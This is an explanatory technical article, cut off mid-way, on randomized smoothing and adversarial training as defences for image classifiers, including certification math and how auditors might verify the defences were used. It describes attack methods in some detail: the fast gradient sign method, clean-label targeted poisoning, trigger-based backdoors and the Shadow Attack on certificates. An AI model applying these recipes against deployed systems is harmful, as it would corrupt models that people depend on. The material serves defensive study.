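# Randomized smoothing and adversarial training as defences against evasion and poisoning, and how to verify that they were used

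## What are evasion and poisoning, and what do the two defences promise?

Randomized smoothing and adversarial training are methods for making machine-learning models harder to attack. Randomized smoothing runs a model on many noisy copies of the same input and returns the most common answer. Adversarial training trains the model on inputs that an attack algorithm has altered to make it fail. Researchers developed both mainly against evasion, in which an attacker tampers with the inputs of a finished model. In poisoning, an attacker instead tampers with the data that a model learns from, and the case for either defence is less straightforward.

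The standard vocabulary for these attacks comes from AI 100-2, a taxonomy maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

### Classifiers, training runs and checkpoints

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. The usual kind is a neural network, which *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes as a function with adjustable parameters θ. It takes an input x, such as an image given as a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each category. The category with the highest probability is the answer. Most of the parameters are weights, and a large network has millions of them.

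To train a network, the developer needs a set of inputs with correct labels and a loss function L, which is large when the network's probabilities are far from the correct label and small when they are close. Training searches for weights that make the total loss over this set as small as possible. Nobody knows how to find the best weights exactly for a large network, so training code works in small steps. At each step it takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient of the loss. The gradient has one number per weight, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The code then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

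A training run is the whole sequence of these steps, and it can last weeks. The code usually saves checkpoints during the run. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one point in training, sometimes with the optimizer state (the running totals that the update rule carries from one step to the next). At the end, the developer measures accuracy on labelled examples that were not used in training.

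### Evasion

An evasion attack alters an input at test time so that a finished model gets it wrong. The attacker can use the same gradient calculation as the developer, pointed at a different target: the weights stay fixed, and the question is how the loss changes with each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

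x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here y is the correct label and ε is a small number. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the sign of the gradient at each pixel determines whether the attack makes that pixel brighter or darker, and that the attack shifts all pixels at once. This takes a single backward pass through the network. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces a well-known example in which a network labels a photograph "panda" before the change and "gibbon" after it, while a person sees no difference. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007 for their demonstration, which is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

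Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes matter because networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by ε·m·n. With many thousands of pixels, shifts too small to see add up to a large change in the output. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on features of images that do not match human perception.

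### Poisoning

A poisoning attack alters training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. Attackers often don't need to break into a developer's systems, because developers collect much of their data from the open web. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that an outsider can put corrupted files online and wait for a scraper to collect them. Poisoning attacks have different goals.

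**Targeted poisoning** changes the model's answer on one or a few chosen inputs. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes such an attack on a classifier that tells dogs from fish. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to mistake a particular test image of a fish for a dog. The attacker adjusts a picture of a dog until the network's internal representation of it is close to that of the target fish, while penalising large changes to the picture. The picture still looks like a dog, so a human labels it "dog". When the developer trains on it, the boundary between the categories moves to put the altered picture on the dog side, and the target fish ends up on that side too, so the model classifies it as a dog.

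One such image was enough in all 1,099 trials, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average, from 99.5%. But the setting favoured the attacker. Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an existing network. That layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training examples (1,801), so it could fit almost anything. When they retrained all layers of a different network, they needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

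**Backdoor poisoning** makes a model behave differently only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Gu and colleagues trained a US traffic-sign classifier that classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped by less than 1%. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, and accuracy was 25% worse on average when the trigger was present. The attacker has to alter both the training data and, later, the input, whereas the dog-and-fish attack leaves the target image unchanged. Gu and colleagues also consider an attacker who trains the model on a customer's behalf, so the person supplying the training records could be the attacker.

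**Availability poisoning** worsens the model's overall performance until it is of little use. Goldblum and colleagues describe such an attack on SpamBayes, an email filter. The attacker sends spam containing many words that are common in legitimate mail. After training on these messages, correctly labelled as spam, the filter starts to mark legitimate mail as spam. Availability attacks are usually the easiest to notice because they lower ordinary accuracy figures, which targeted and backdoor attacks leave almost unchanged.

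### How much the attacker can change, and what the attacker knows

No defence works against unlimited changes. An attacker who can replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon will get the answer "gibbon", which is then correct. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change they assume the attacker can make. They measure the size of a change with a norm, a rule that combines many pixel changes into one number.

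Suppose an image has three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and an attacker changes those values by +0.02, −0.01 and +0.02.

- The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign: 0.02.
- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squares: √(0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0.0004) = 0.03.

The norm determines which changes the attacker may make. An l-infinity budget of 0.02 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.02. An l2 budget of 0.03 allows a single pixel to change by 0.03 if the others stay the same, which exceeds the l-infinity budget. The two norms can differ more in larger images. Changing each of 10,000 pixel values by 0.01 gives an l-infinity norm of 0.01 and an l2 norm of 1. A budget is therefore meaningless without its norm, and its significance also depends on the images. Goodfellow and colleagues used an l-infinity budget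 of 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that people can still read after a change that large because the images are almost pure black and white.

For poisoning, a budget also has to state how many training examples, or what share of them, the attacker can insert or alter.

Real attackers need not compute gradients or keep their changes within a small l2 or l-infinity budget. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. Most of the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing gradients, and such edits can easily exceed a small budget.

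Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's architecture, parameters and training data. In the strictest version, the adaptive attack, the attacker also knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can typically only send it inputs and see its outputs. Even so, according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also build the adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. White-box attacks are still the better test of a defence because they come closer to the worst case.

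### Three kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a proof that no change within the budget alters the answer.

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. Under a particular attack with a particular budget, it still classifies 60 correctly, and for 45 there is a proof that no attack within that budget can change the correct answer. A stronger attack within the budget could fool the model on more images, but not on those 45. The model's robust accuracy of 60% is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy against the best possible attack within the budget, and its certified accuracy of 45% is a lower limit.

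An empirical defence is supported only by robust accuracy, meaning the model's measured accuracy under attack, whereas a certified defence comes with a proof. The distinction matters because empirical defences have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues describe how one research team bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another bypassed 13 published defences by tailoring new attacks to each one. Vassilev and colleagues count adversarial training and randomized smoothing among the few approaches that have proved resilient.

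### The two defences

Adversarial training is an empirical defence. In the original version by Goodfellow and colleagues, the training code attacks each example with the fast gradient sign method, then minimises an equal mix of the losses on the clean and attacked examples. Because the weights keep changing, the code must keep generating new attacks against the current network. Later versions mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack that takes repeated small steps. The result is an ordinary network with different weights, and running it involves no extra steps.

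Randomized smoothing is a certified defence that works largely at prediction time. To answer a query, the system adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the trained network (the base classifier) on each and returns the most common answer. This voting procedure is called the smoothed classifier. If the majority is clear enough, a theorem gives an l2 distance within which no change to the input can alter the result. An ordinary network performs poorly on noisy inputs, so developers usually also add noise to the training inputs, which is called noise augmentation. The guarantee covers only some test inputs, and how many depends on the budget, the data and the model.

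Neither method, in its basic form, deals with poisoned data. A smoothing certificate covers small changes to the input of a given network, and it holds even if poisoned data taught that network to give wrong answers. To protect against poisoning, researchers have applied the randomization to the training set. Vassilev and colleagues list a version that guards against flipped labels and another, BagFlip, that trains on random subsets of the data and adds noise to both training and test examples. They do not list adversarial training among the mitigations for poisoned classifiers.

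| Defence | Threat | What it protects | Proved or measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Evasion | The answer on a given test input, against changes within an l2 budget | Proved, for the inputs where the vote is clear enough |
| Randomized smoothing | Poisoning | The answer on a given test input, against a limited amount of altered training data | Proved, but only for versions that also randomize the training data |
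| Adversarial training | Evasion | Answers on test inputs altered within roughly the budget used in training | Measured, against the attacks that someone has tried |
| Adversarial training | Poisoning | Nothing by design; some poisons may lose force as a side effect | Measured at best |

### Why the use of a defence needs checking

A developer who promises to use one of these defences has reasons to break that promise. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because the code must generate attacks throughout the run, and Vassilev and colleagues note that it usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Randomized smoothing also lowers accuracy, and it multiplies the compute needed for each prediction. A developer under pressure could skip the defence or apply a weaker form of it.

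Tests on unaltered images would not show this. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a large network had a test error of 1.14% without adversarial training and about 0.78% with it. The defence slightly improved clean accuracy here, which is unusual. On images altered with the fast gradient sign method, the error rate was 89.4% for a network without adversarial training and 17.9% for one with it. The clean test results gave almost no hint of this difference. This is an old result on an easy dataset, and a stronger attack would probably do more damage to the defended network.

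An outside auditor may be asked to confirm a process claim, that the developer carried out a certain step in training, or a property claim, that the finished model behaves robustly. Evidence for a process claim need not support a property claim. In a control experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images altered with random noise instead of adversarial changes of the same maximum size. Under attack, those networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the images, depending on the type of noise. A developer who had trained a model this way could truthfully report having altered the training images within the stated size limit.

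## How does randomized smoothing guard against evasion, and where does its guarantee end?

The boundary between two categories may run very close to an image, so a tiny shift can change an ordinary network's answer. In randomized smoothing, the noisy copies still come from almost the same region after a slight shift, so the vote can't change much. A theorem builds on this to give a distance within which the answer cannot change.

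### The smoothed classifier

Let f be the base classifier and g the smoothed classifier. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of x:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here η is the noise, made up of one independent Gaussian random number for each pixel value, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The developer chooses σ, the noise level, and normally uses the same one for every input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.5 is very heavy noise, far larger than the changes it protects against.

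Lecuyer and colleagues first proved a guarantee for this kind of vote, using mathematics from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues improved on it. Both results understated how robust the smoothed classifier is. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares, and most later work uses their formula.

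### The theorem, and why it holds for any network

Suppose f assigns class A to a noisy copy of x with probability at least p_A, and assigns every other class with probability at most p_B, which is smaller. Then g returns A for every input whose l2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian random number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The certified radius R is larger when the noise is stronger and when A wins the vote by more. Most implementations set p_B = 1 − p_A, the worst case, in which the runner-up gets every vote that A doesn't. The formula then simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is positive only if A wins more than half of the vote. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

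The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. When an attacker shifts x by δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. We know only that the base classifier f assigns A to at least 90% of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider the worst case, a classifier that meets this condition but assigns A to as little of the shifted cloud as possible.

This worst classifier must label 90% of the original cloud as A while giving A the smallest possible share of the shifted cloud. To do this, it assigns A to the points that are much more likely in the original cloud than in the shifted one, because they add a lot to the required 90% and little to A's new share. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, shows that no other choice of points gives A a smaller share. For two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, the ratio between the two likelihoods depends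 only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the near side and B on the far side.

For a flat cut, A's share of the vote after the shift is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the l2 length of the shift. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, a shift of 0.3 leaves A with 75% of the vote, a shift of 0.5 leaves it with 61%, and a shift of 0.64 leaves it with exactly half. Any other base classifier leaves A with at least as much, however complicated its boundary is. This is why the theorem needs no assumptions about the network.

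Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is tight. For any shift longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares at x but a different winner after the shift. Guaranteeing a larger radius would therefore require more information about f than the vote shares. The guarantee's generality was important in 2019 because rival methods analysed networks layer by layer, and none had worked on networks large enough for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

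The same reasoning works for other kinds of noise and input. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states it in a general form and applies it to the training labels. Text needs noise that suits words instead of pixels.

### Computing a certificate by sampling

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by running the network many times. Their certification procedure has four steps:

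1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies (100 in most of their experiments) and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Draw n fresh noisy copies (usually 100,000) and count how many of them f assigns to the candidate. Reusing the copies from step 1 would bias the count upwards.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from this count. The procedure allows a small probability α, usually 0.001, that the true value lies below the bound.
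4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and about 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies get the same class. The lower bound is then about 0.9, and the certified radius is again 0.64.

If all 100,000 copies get the same class, the bound still falls short of 1, because a class with a true probability slightly below 1 could also win every vote by luck. The chance of n unanimous votes is p_A multiplied by itself n times. The bound is the value at which this chance equals α, which is α^(1/n), or 0.99993 in this case. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, the radius is about 1.9. No image can get a larger certificate with these settings, even if the network would never change its answer. More samples raise this limit very slowly:

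| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower bound on p_A (α = 0.001) | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Certification is slow as a result. On one graphics card from 2018, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per image for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and 110 seconds per image for ImageNet. The guarantee is also statistical. For each image, the procedure has up to a 0.1% chance of returning too large a radius, so a developer who certifies 10,000 images should allow for about ten false certificates.

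A system that only has to classify an input, without certifying a radius, can use far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues give a separate prediction procedure that returns the leading class if its lead over the runner-up is unlikely to be chance, and otherwise abstains. On ImageNet, a prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, and the procedure abstained on 12% of images. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000.

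An attacker can exploit abstentions. A change slightly smaller than R can bring the vote close to a tie, and the prediction procedure will then often abstain. The theorem guarantees only that no other class wins the vote, and in a system that has to act, an abstention could be just as harmful as a changed prediction.

The classifier in the theorem also differs from the one that runs. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, point out that the certificate describes an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, whereas a real system takes a limited sample and may answer differently from one call to the next. The prediction procedure keeps the chance of returning the wrong winner below α. A system that takes a simple majority of a few copies and never abstains lacks this protection. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding errors can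 affect a recomputed certificate.

### Preparing the base classifier

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius will be zero for most images if the network can't recognise them under noise. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, using CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. At a radius of zero, standard smoothing gave a correct, certified answer on 8.4% of test images when the base classifier had trained only on clean images, and on 63.4% when it had trained on noisy ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.4% and 56.5%.

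Ordinary networks fail this badly because noisy copies are nothing like their training data. The l2 length of the noise is roughly σ times the square root of the number of pixel values. For a standard ImageNet input and σ = 0.5, this is about 194, or half the largest possible distance between two images.

**Noise augmentation** is the simplest remedy. The training code draws fresh noise at each step. Cohen and colleagues use the same σ in training as at test time.

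**Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier** gave Salman and colleagues larger certified radii, according to *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020). During training, an attack looks for a small change to the image that makes the vote over noisy copies give the wrong label, and the network then trains on the altered image. This combines the two defences, but the certificate still comes only from the vote at test time.

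**Denoised smoothing** puts a second network, the denoiser, in front of an ordinary classifier to remove noise from each copy before it is classified. The theorem makes no assumptions about the base classifier f, so f can be the denoiser and the ordinary classifier combined. Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so developers can often use existing models for both parts.

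The last method leaves the classifier's weights identical to those of an undefended model, and the records of its training contain no sign of the defence. An auditor who looked only at the classifier's checkpoints could conclude that the developer hadn't used smoothing, even if the deployed system came with valid certificates. An auditor could also make the opposite mistake after seeing noise augmentation in the training code and logs. If the developer runs the deployed network once per query without noise, there is no vote and the guarantee doesn't apply. Evidence about training can therefore support a process claim about noise augmentation, but a claim about certified robustness also depends on the code that answers queries.

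### Certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an l2 radius of 0.5. No other type of certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet images. Accuracy on unaltered images was 67% at the same noise level. They tested 500 images, so the certified figure has a sampling error of about two percentage points.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) reran denoised smoothing with an off-the-shelf classifier and tested a new method that adapts the noise level to each image. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose HyCAS, a design that also adds randomness inside the network and limits how fast its outputs can change.

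| ImageNet, % certified at l2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 67 | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Denoiser with untouched classifier, σ = 0.5 (Sun and colleagues) | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 0 |
| Denoiser with untouched classifier, σ = 1.0 (Sun and colleagues) | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 24.0 |
| Noise level adapted to each image (Sun and colleagues) | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 |
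| HyCAS, σ = 0.5 (Dhar and colleagues) | 69.2 | 53.9 | 41.1 | 24.8 |

At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 49% to about 64%. Much of this gain probably comes from larger networks. Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a mid-sized network for its time, while the denoised version passes every noisy copy through a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and then a classifier with 305 million.

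Readers can check such tables against the limit on unanimous votes. Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.5 for their 19% result at radius 2.0, but 100,000 samples at that noise level can't certify a radius above 1.9. The result therefore probably belongs to σ = 1.0, where accuracy on unaltered images was only 44%.

The HyCAS results need more caution. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, Dhar and colleagues report certifying 8.5% of images at radius 2.0. A Gaussian vote would need about 10¹⁶ unanimous copies to certify that radius, so the figure can only come from the separate certificate they derive from the limits built into the network. Their table also gives standard smoothing zero on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and σ = 0.25, where Cohen and colleagues reported 49%, so at least some of the comparison is unreliable.

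Lin and colleagues reran the 2019 method on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 and certified 41.4% of images at radius 0.5 and 21.8% at radius 1.0. In tests by Sun and colleagues at the same noise level, denoised smoothing certified 49.5% and 28.6%. Even with the newer method, more than two thirds of the images have no correct certified answer at radius 1.0.

### What stronger noise costs

Stronger noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the image. The results for denoised smoothing on CIFAR-10 by Sun and colleagues, with 10,000 noisy copies per image, show how steep the trade-off is:

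| CIFAR-10, % certified at l2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |

A developer who wants some protection at radius 2.0 must accept a system that fails on more than half of unaltered images. Training on noisy images reduces this loss of accuracy but doesn't eliminate it. Maho and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet at σ = 0.15. After training with noise, it lost about as much at σ = 0.25.

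Sun and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by choosing a noise level for each image. An attacker could try to influence this choice, so a second smoothed classifier makes and certifies it. The final radius is the smaller of the radius for the noise level and the radius for the answer. Certification takes about 60% longer than with standard smoothing. On ImageNet, the method certifies some images at radius 2.0, where a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies none. It does slightly worse than that fixed level at every smaller radius in their table, so some of the trade-off remains.

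Smoothing can also harm some classes more than others. Suppose inputs are points on a line, class A covers the interval from −1 to 1, and class B covers everything else. At the centre of the interval, A gets 95% of the vote with σ = 0.5 and 68% with σ = 1, but only 38% with σ = 2. At that noise level, the smoothed classifier never returns A, because every other point gives A even fewer votes. Classes that occupy small regions surrounded by other classes are therefore the most affected. Maho and colleagues derive a similar effect from the curvature of the boundary: smoothing moves it closer to images in bulging (convex) regions and further from images in hollow (concave) ones.

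Real networks are more complicated than this example, partly because noise augmentation also changes the base classifier. But a single certified accuracy for the whole test set can still hide a class that the system has almost stopped recognising. Separate figures for each class would reveal it.

### High-dimensional images

An l2 radius of 0.5 covers changing one pixel value by 127 brightness levels (out of 255), ten values by about 40 levels each, or 1,000 values by 4 levels each.

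A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. If an attacker changes all of them by the same amount e, the l2 length of the change is e multiplied by the square root of 150,528, or about 388e. To stay within the certified radius of 0.5, e must be below 0.0013, so the l2 certificate guarantees an l-infinity budget of only about a third of one brightness level. An 8-bit image file can't store a change that small. If an attacker moved every value by one full level, the smallest step available, the l2 length would be about 1.5, three times the certified radius.

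Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel value in their panda image by 0.007, which gives an l2 length of about 2.7 for an image of this size. In 2019, only 12% of ImageNet images had a correct certificate at radius 3.0, so for most images the certificate would not have covered an attack of this kind.

Other noise distributions don't seem to solve the problem. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) summarises several impossibility results. One shows that, for a class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable radius in an l_p norm shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), where d is the number of pixel values. This bound doesn't shrink for the l2 norm, where the exponent is zero, but for the l-infinity norm it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, as in the calculation above. Another result shows that certifying high-dimensional images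 can require so much noise that the classifier becomes useless.

Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic about large images. They argue that a classifier can tolerate more noise at higher resolution, because the same object covers more pixels and the noise partly averages out. A developer can then increase σ and certify a larger l2 radius. This fairly answers the concern that the formula does not account for resolution, but it helps less with l-infinity attacks. If an image has four times as many pixels in each direction, averaging allows roughly four times as much noise and so a radius four times as large. But the same change per pixel also has four times the l2 length, so the guaranteed change per pixel stays about the same.

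Ettedgui and colleagues blame the certificates rather than smoothing itself. The standard certificate uses only the vote shares at one noise level, so it is calculated for the worst case that fits them, a flat decision boundary. If the real boundary is curved, the smoothed classifier may be much more robust than the certificate shows, and the gap can grow with dimension. In a test on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, they found signs of this underestimate for nearly half of the correctly classified images. They prove that measuring the votes under many noise distributions could bring the certified radius as close as desired to the true one. However, the number of distributions in their general proof grows exponentially with dimension, so the method isn't yet practical for images.

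Attack experiments also suggest that certified radii understate robustness. Maho and colleagues ran three black-box attacks against smoothed ImageNet classifiers, with up to 2,000 queries per image, and the changes that fooled the classifiers were at least 30 times as large as the certified radii. But a white-box attack could well succeed with a smaller change, so the smallest change that fools a classifier lies between the certified radius and the size these attacks needed.

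### Certificates on wrong answers

A certificate establishes that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within R of the input, but not that the answer is correct, because the theorem doesn't involve the correct label. If f mistakes nearly all noisy copies of a swan for a hook, the certified radius for "hook" will be large.

Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it counts only correct answers, but a deployed system has no labels to check its answers against. Suppose it receives an altered image and certifies its answer at radius 0.5. If the attacker's change was smaller than 0.5, the original image would have received the same answer. If the change was larger, the certificate does not show what answer the original would have received.

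Ghiasi and colleagues' Shadow Attack exploits this gap. It penalises changes that people notice, such as rough textures and shifts in colour, but doesn't limit the l2 length of the overall change. The result is often a smooth change in brightness. To get a certificate for the wrong answer, the attack optimises the image so that the network gives the same wrong class to 400 noisy copies at once.

The less restricted version of the attack succeeded on every image Ghiasi and colleagues tried, except where the smoothed classifier abstained. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the altered images received a mean certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. An operator who trusted answers with larger certificates would have trusted the attacker's images more. The pattern was weaker on ImageNet, where the altered images had a mean radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5 and the natural ones 0.61, although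 the researchers tried only ten target classes there to save compute.

These certificates were all true, because no image within the stated distance got a different answer. The attack shows only that a certificate is poor evidence of a correct answer when attackers can exceed the l2 budget, as real attackers do when they crop, mask and blur images.

### Cheaper certificates, and what they give up

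Sampling takes a lot of computation, so several recent methods try to certify inputs with fewer runs of the network. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the full certificate with a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using unlabelled images, which must resemble the inputs the system will receive. The method limits the average rate of false approvals, where the test approves an input even though an attack within the budget has changed the answer.

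On ImageNet, at a small radius of 0.14, standard smoothing certified 70% of images using 2,000 runs per image. The quick test approved 56% using 51 runs per image, 50 for the vote and one for the test. A combined version, which runs the full certificate only when the quick test rejects an image, approved 72% but needed 829 runs per image on average.

The saving comes from a weaker guarantee. Standard smoothing limits the chance of error for each image separately. The quick test allowed an error rate of 5% on average over all inputs, and Zargarbashi and colleagues state that this limit doesn't apply to any particular input or class. The false approvals could therefore all involve one type of image. The average is also taken over possible calibration samples, so the error rate for a particular sample can exceed 5%. This guarantee may be acceptable for a system that processes many low-stakes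 images, but it would be a poor basis for a claim about a specific decision.

Lin and colleagues run the network on far fewer noisy samples. They run it on the clean image, approximate its response to noise with a linear formula, and draw the votes from a simple probability distribution fitted to this formula. This cut the time to certify a CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 seconds to 0.7, and an ImageNet image from 123.5 seconds to 10.8. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a very small computer, the time for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4.

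Lin and colleagues present this as a certificate for networks trained without noise, but their own results raise a doubt about it. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the new method certified a correct answer for 85.4% of images at radius zero, while direct sampling of networks trained without noise did so for 8.4%. Both methods issue a certificate only when they conclude that more than half of the noisy copies get the same answer. If 100,000 actual runs support this conclusion for 8.4% of images, a formula that supports it for 85.4% is unlikely to describe the same votes. The formula more likely certifies the linear approximation than the network. Lin and colleagues bound part of the approximation error, but their bound assumes that the noise has little effect on the network's outputs, and they don't subtract the error from the radius. A developer who relied on this method should at least compare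 it with direct sampling on some images.

Even a small change to how votes are counted can break the proof. Some systems discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure and count votes only among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the usual formula then fails. If a system discards nine out of ten copies and 90% of the remaining ones get class A, only 9% of all copies were both kept and assigned class A. The Gaussian argument controls this 9% share, not the 90%. An attacker who shifts the input can also change the fraction of copies discarded, which the formula doesn't account for.

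Khilji and colleagues give an example with a single input value and σ = 1, in which the filter keeps only copies where the network is more than 90% confident. At the input −0.1, the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. For a filter that other researchers had released, they also found inputs within the claimed radii where the answer changed. They prove that, for an arbitrary filter, the shares among the remaining copies aren't enough on their own to guarantee any positive radius.

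Their correction needs no extra runs of the network. The system keeps its filter but divides each count by the total number of copies it drew, including the discarded ones. It then applies the two-class formula with separate bounds for A and its strongest rival. In the example, this gives a radius of exactly 0.1. An auditor checking such a certificate would need the number of discarded copies as well as the votes.

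## How does adversarial training guard against evasion, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training changes a network's weights so that small changes to an input no longer change the category the network assigns to it. Because the defence is empirical, the strength of the attacks used in training and testing matters a great deal.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a harder goal, a low average loss on the worst version of each example that an attacker could make:

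min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

With the weights fixed, the attacker looks for the change δ within the budget that raises the loss the most, which is the maximum inside the brackets. The minimum outside is the developer's search for weights that keep even this worst loss small.

If the worst loss for an example is close to zero, no change within the budget can make the network misclassify it, and Mądry and colleagues describe this as a security guarantee. But the guarantee depends on finding the true maximum loss. For a large network, training code can only search for a high loss, and failing to find one doesn't prove that no harmful change exists.

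### One training step

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget ε of 8 brightness levels out of 255, with K = 7 attack steps of size α = 2. For each batch, the training code does the following:

1. **Random start.** It adds a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. **Gradient-sign step.** It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeping the weights fixed, and moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
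3. **Projection.** If a pixel value is now more than ε away from its original value, the code moves it back to the nearest allowed one.
4. **Repetition.** It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has taken K steps.
5. **Weight update.** It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their original correct labels, and updates the weights as in ordinary training.

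Steps 2 and 3 together are

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇ₓ′ L(θ, x′, y)) )

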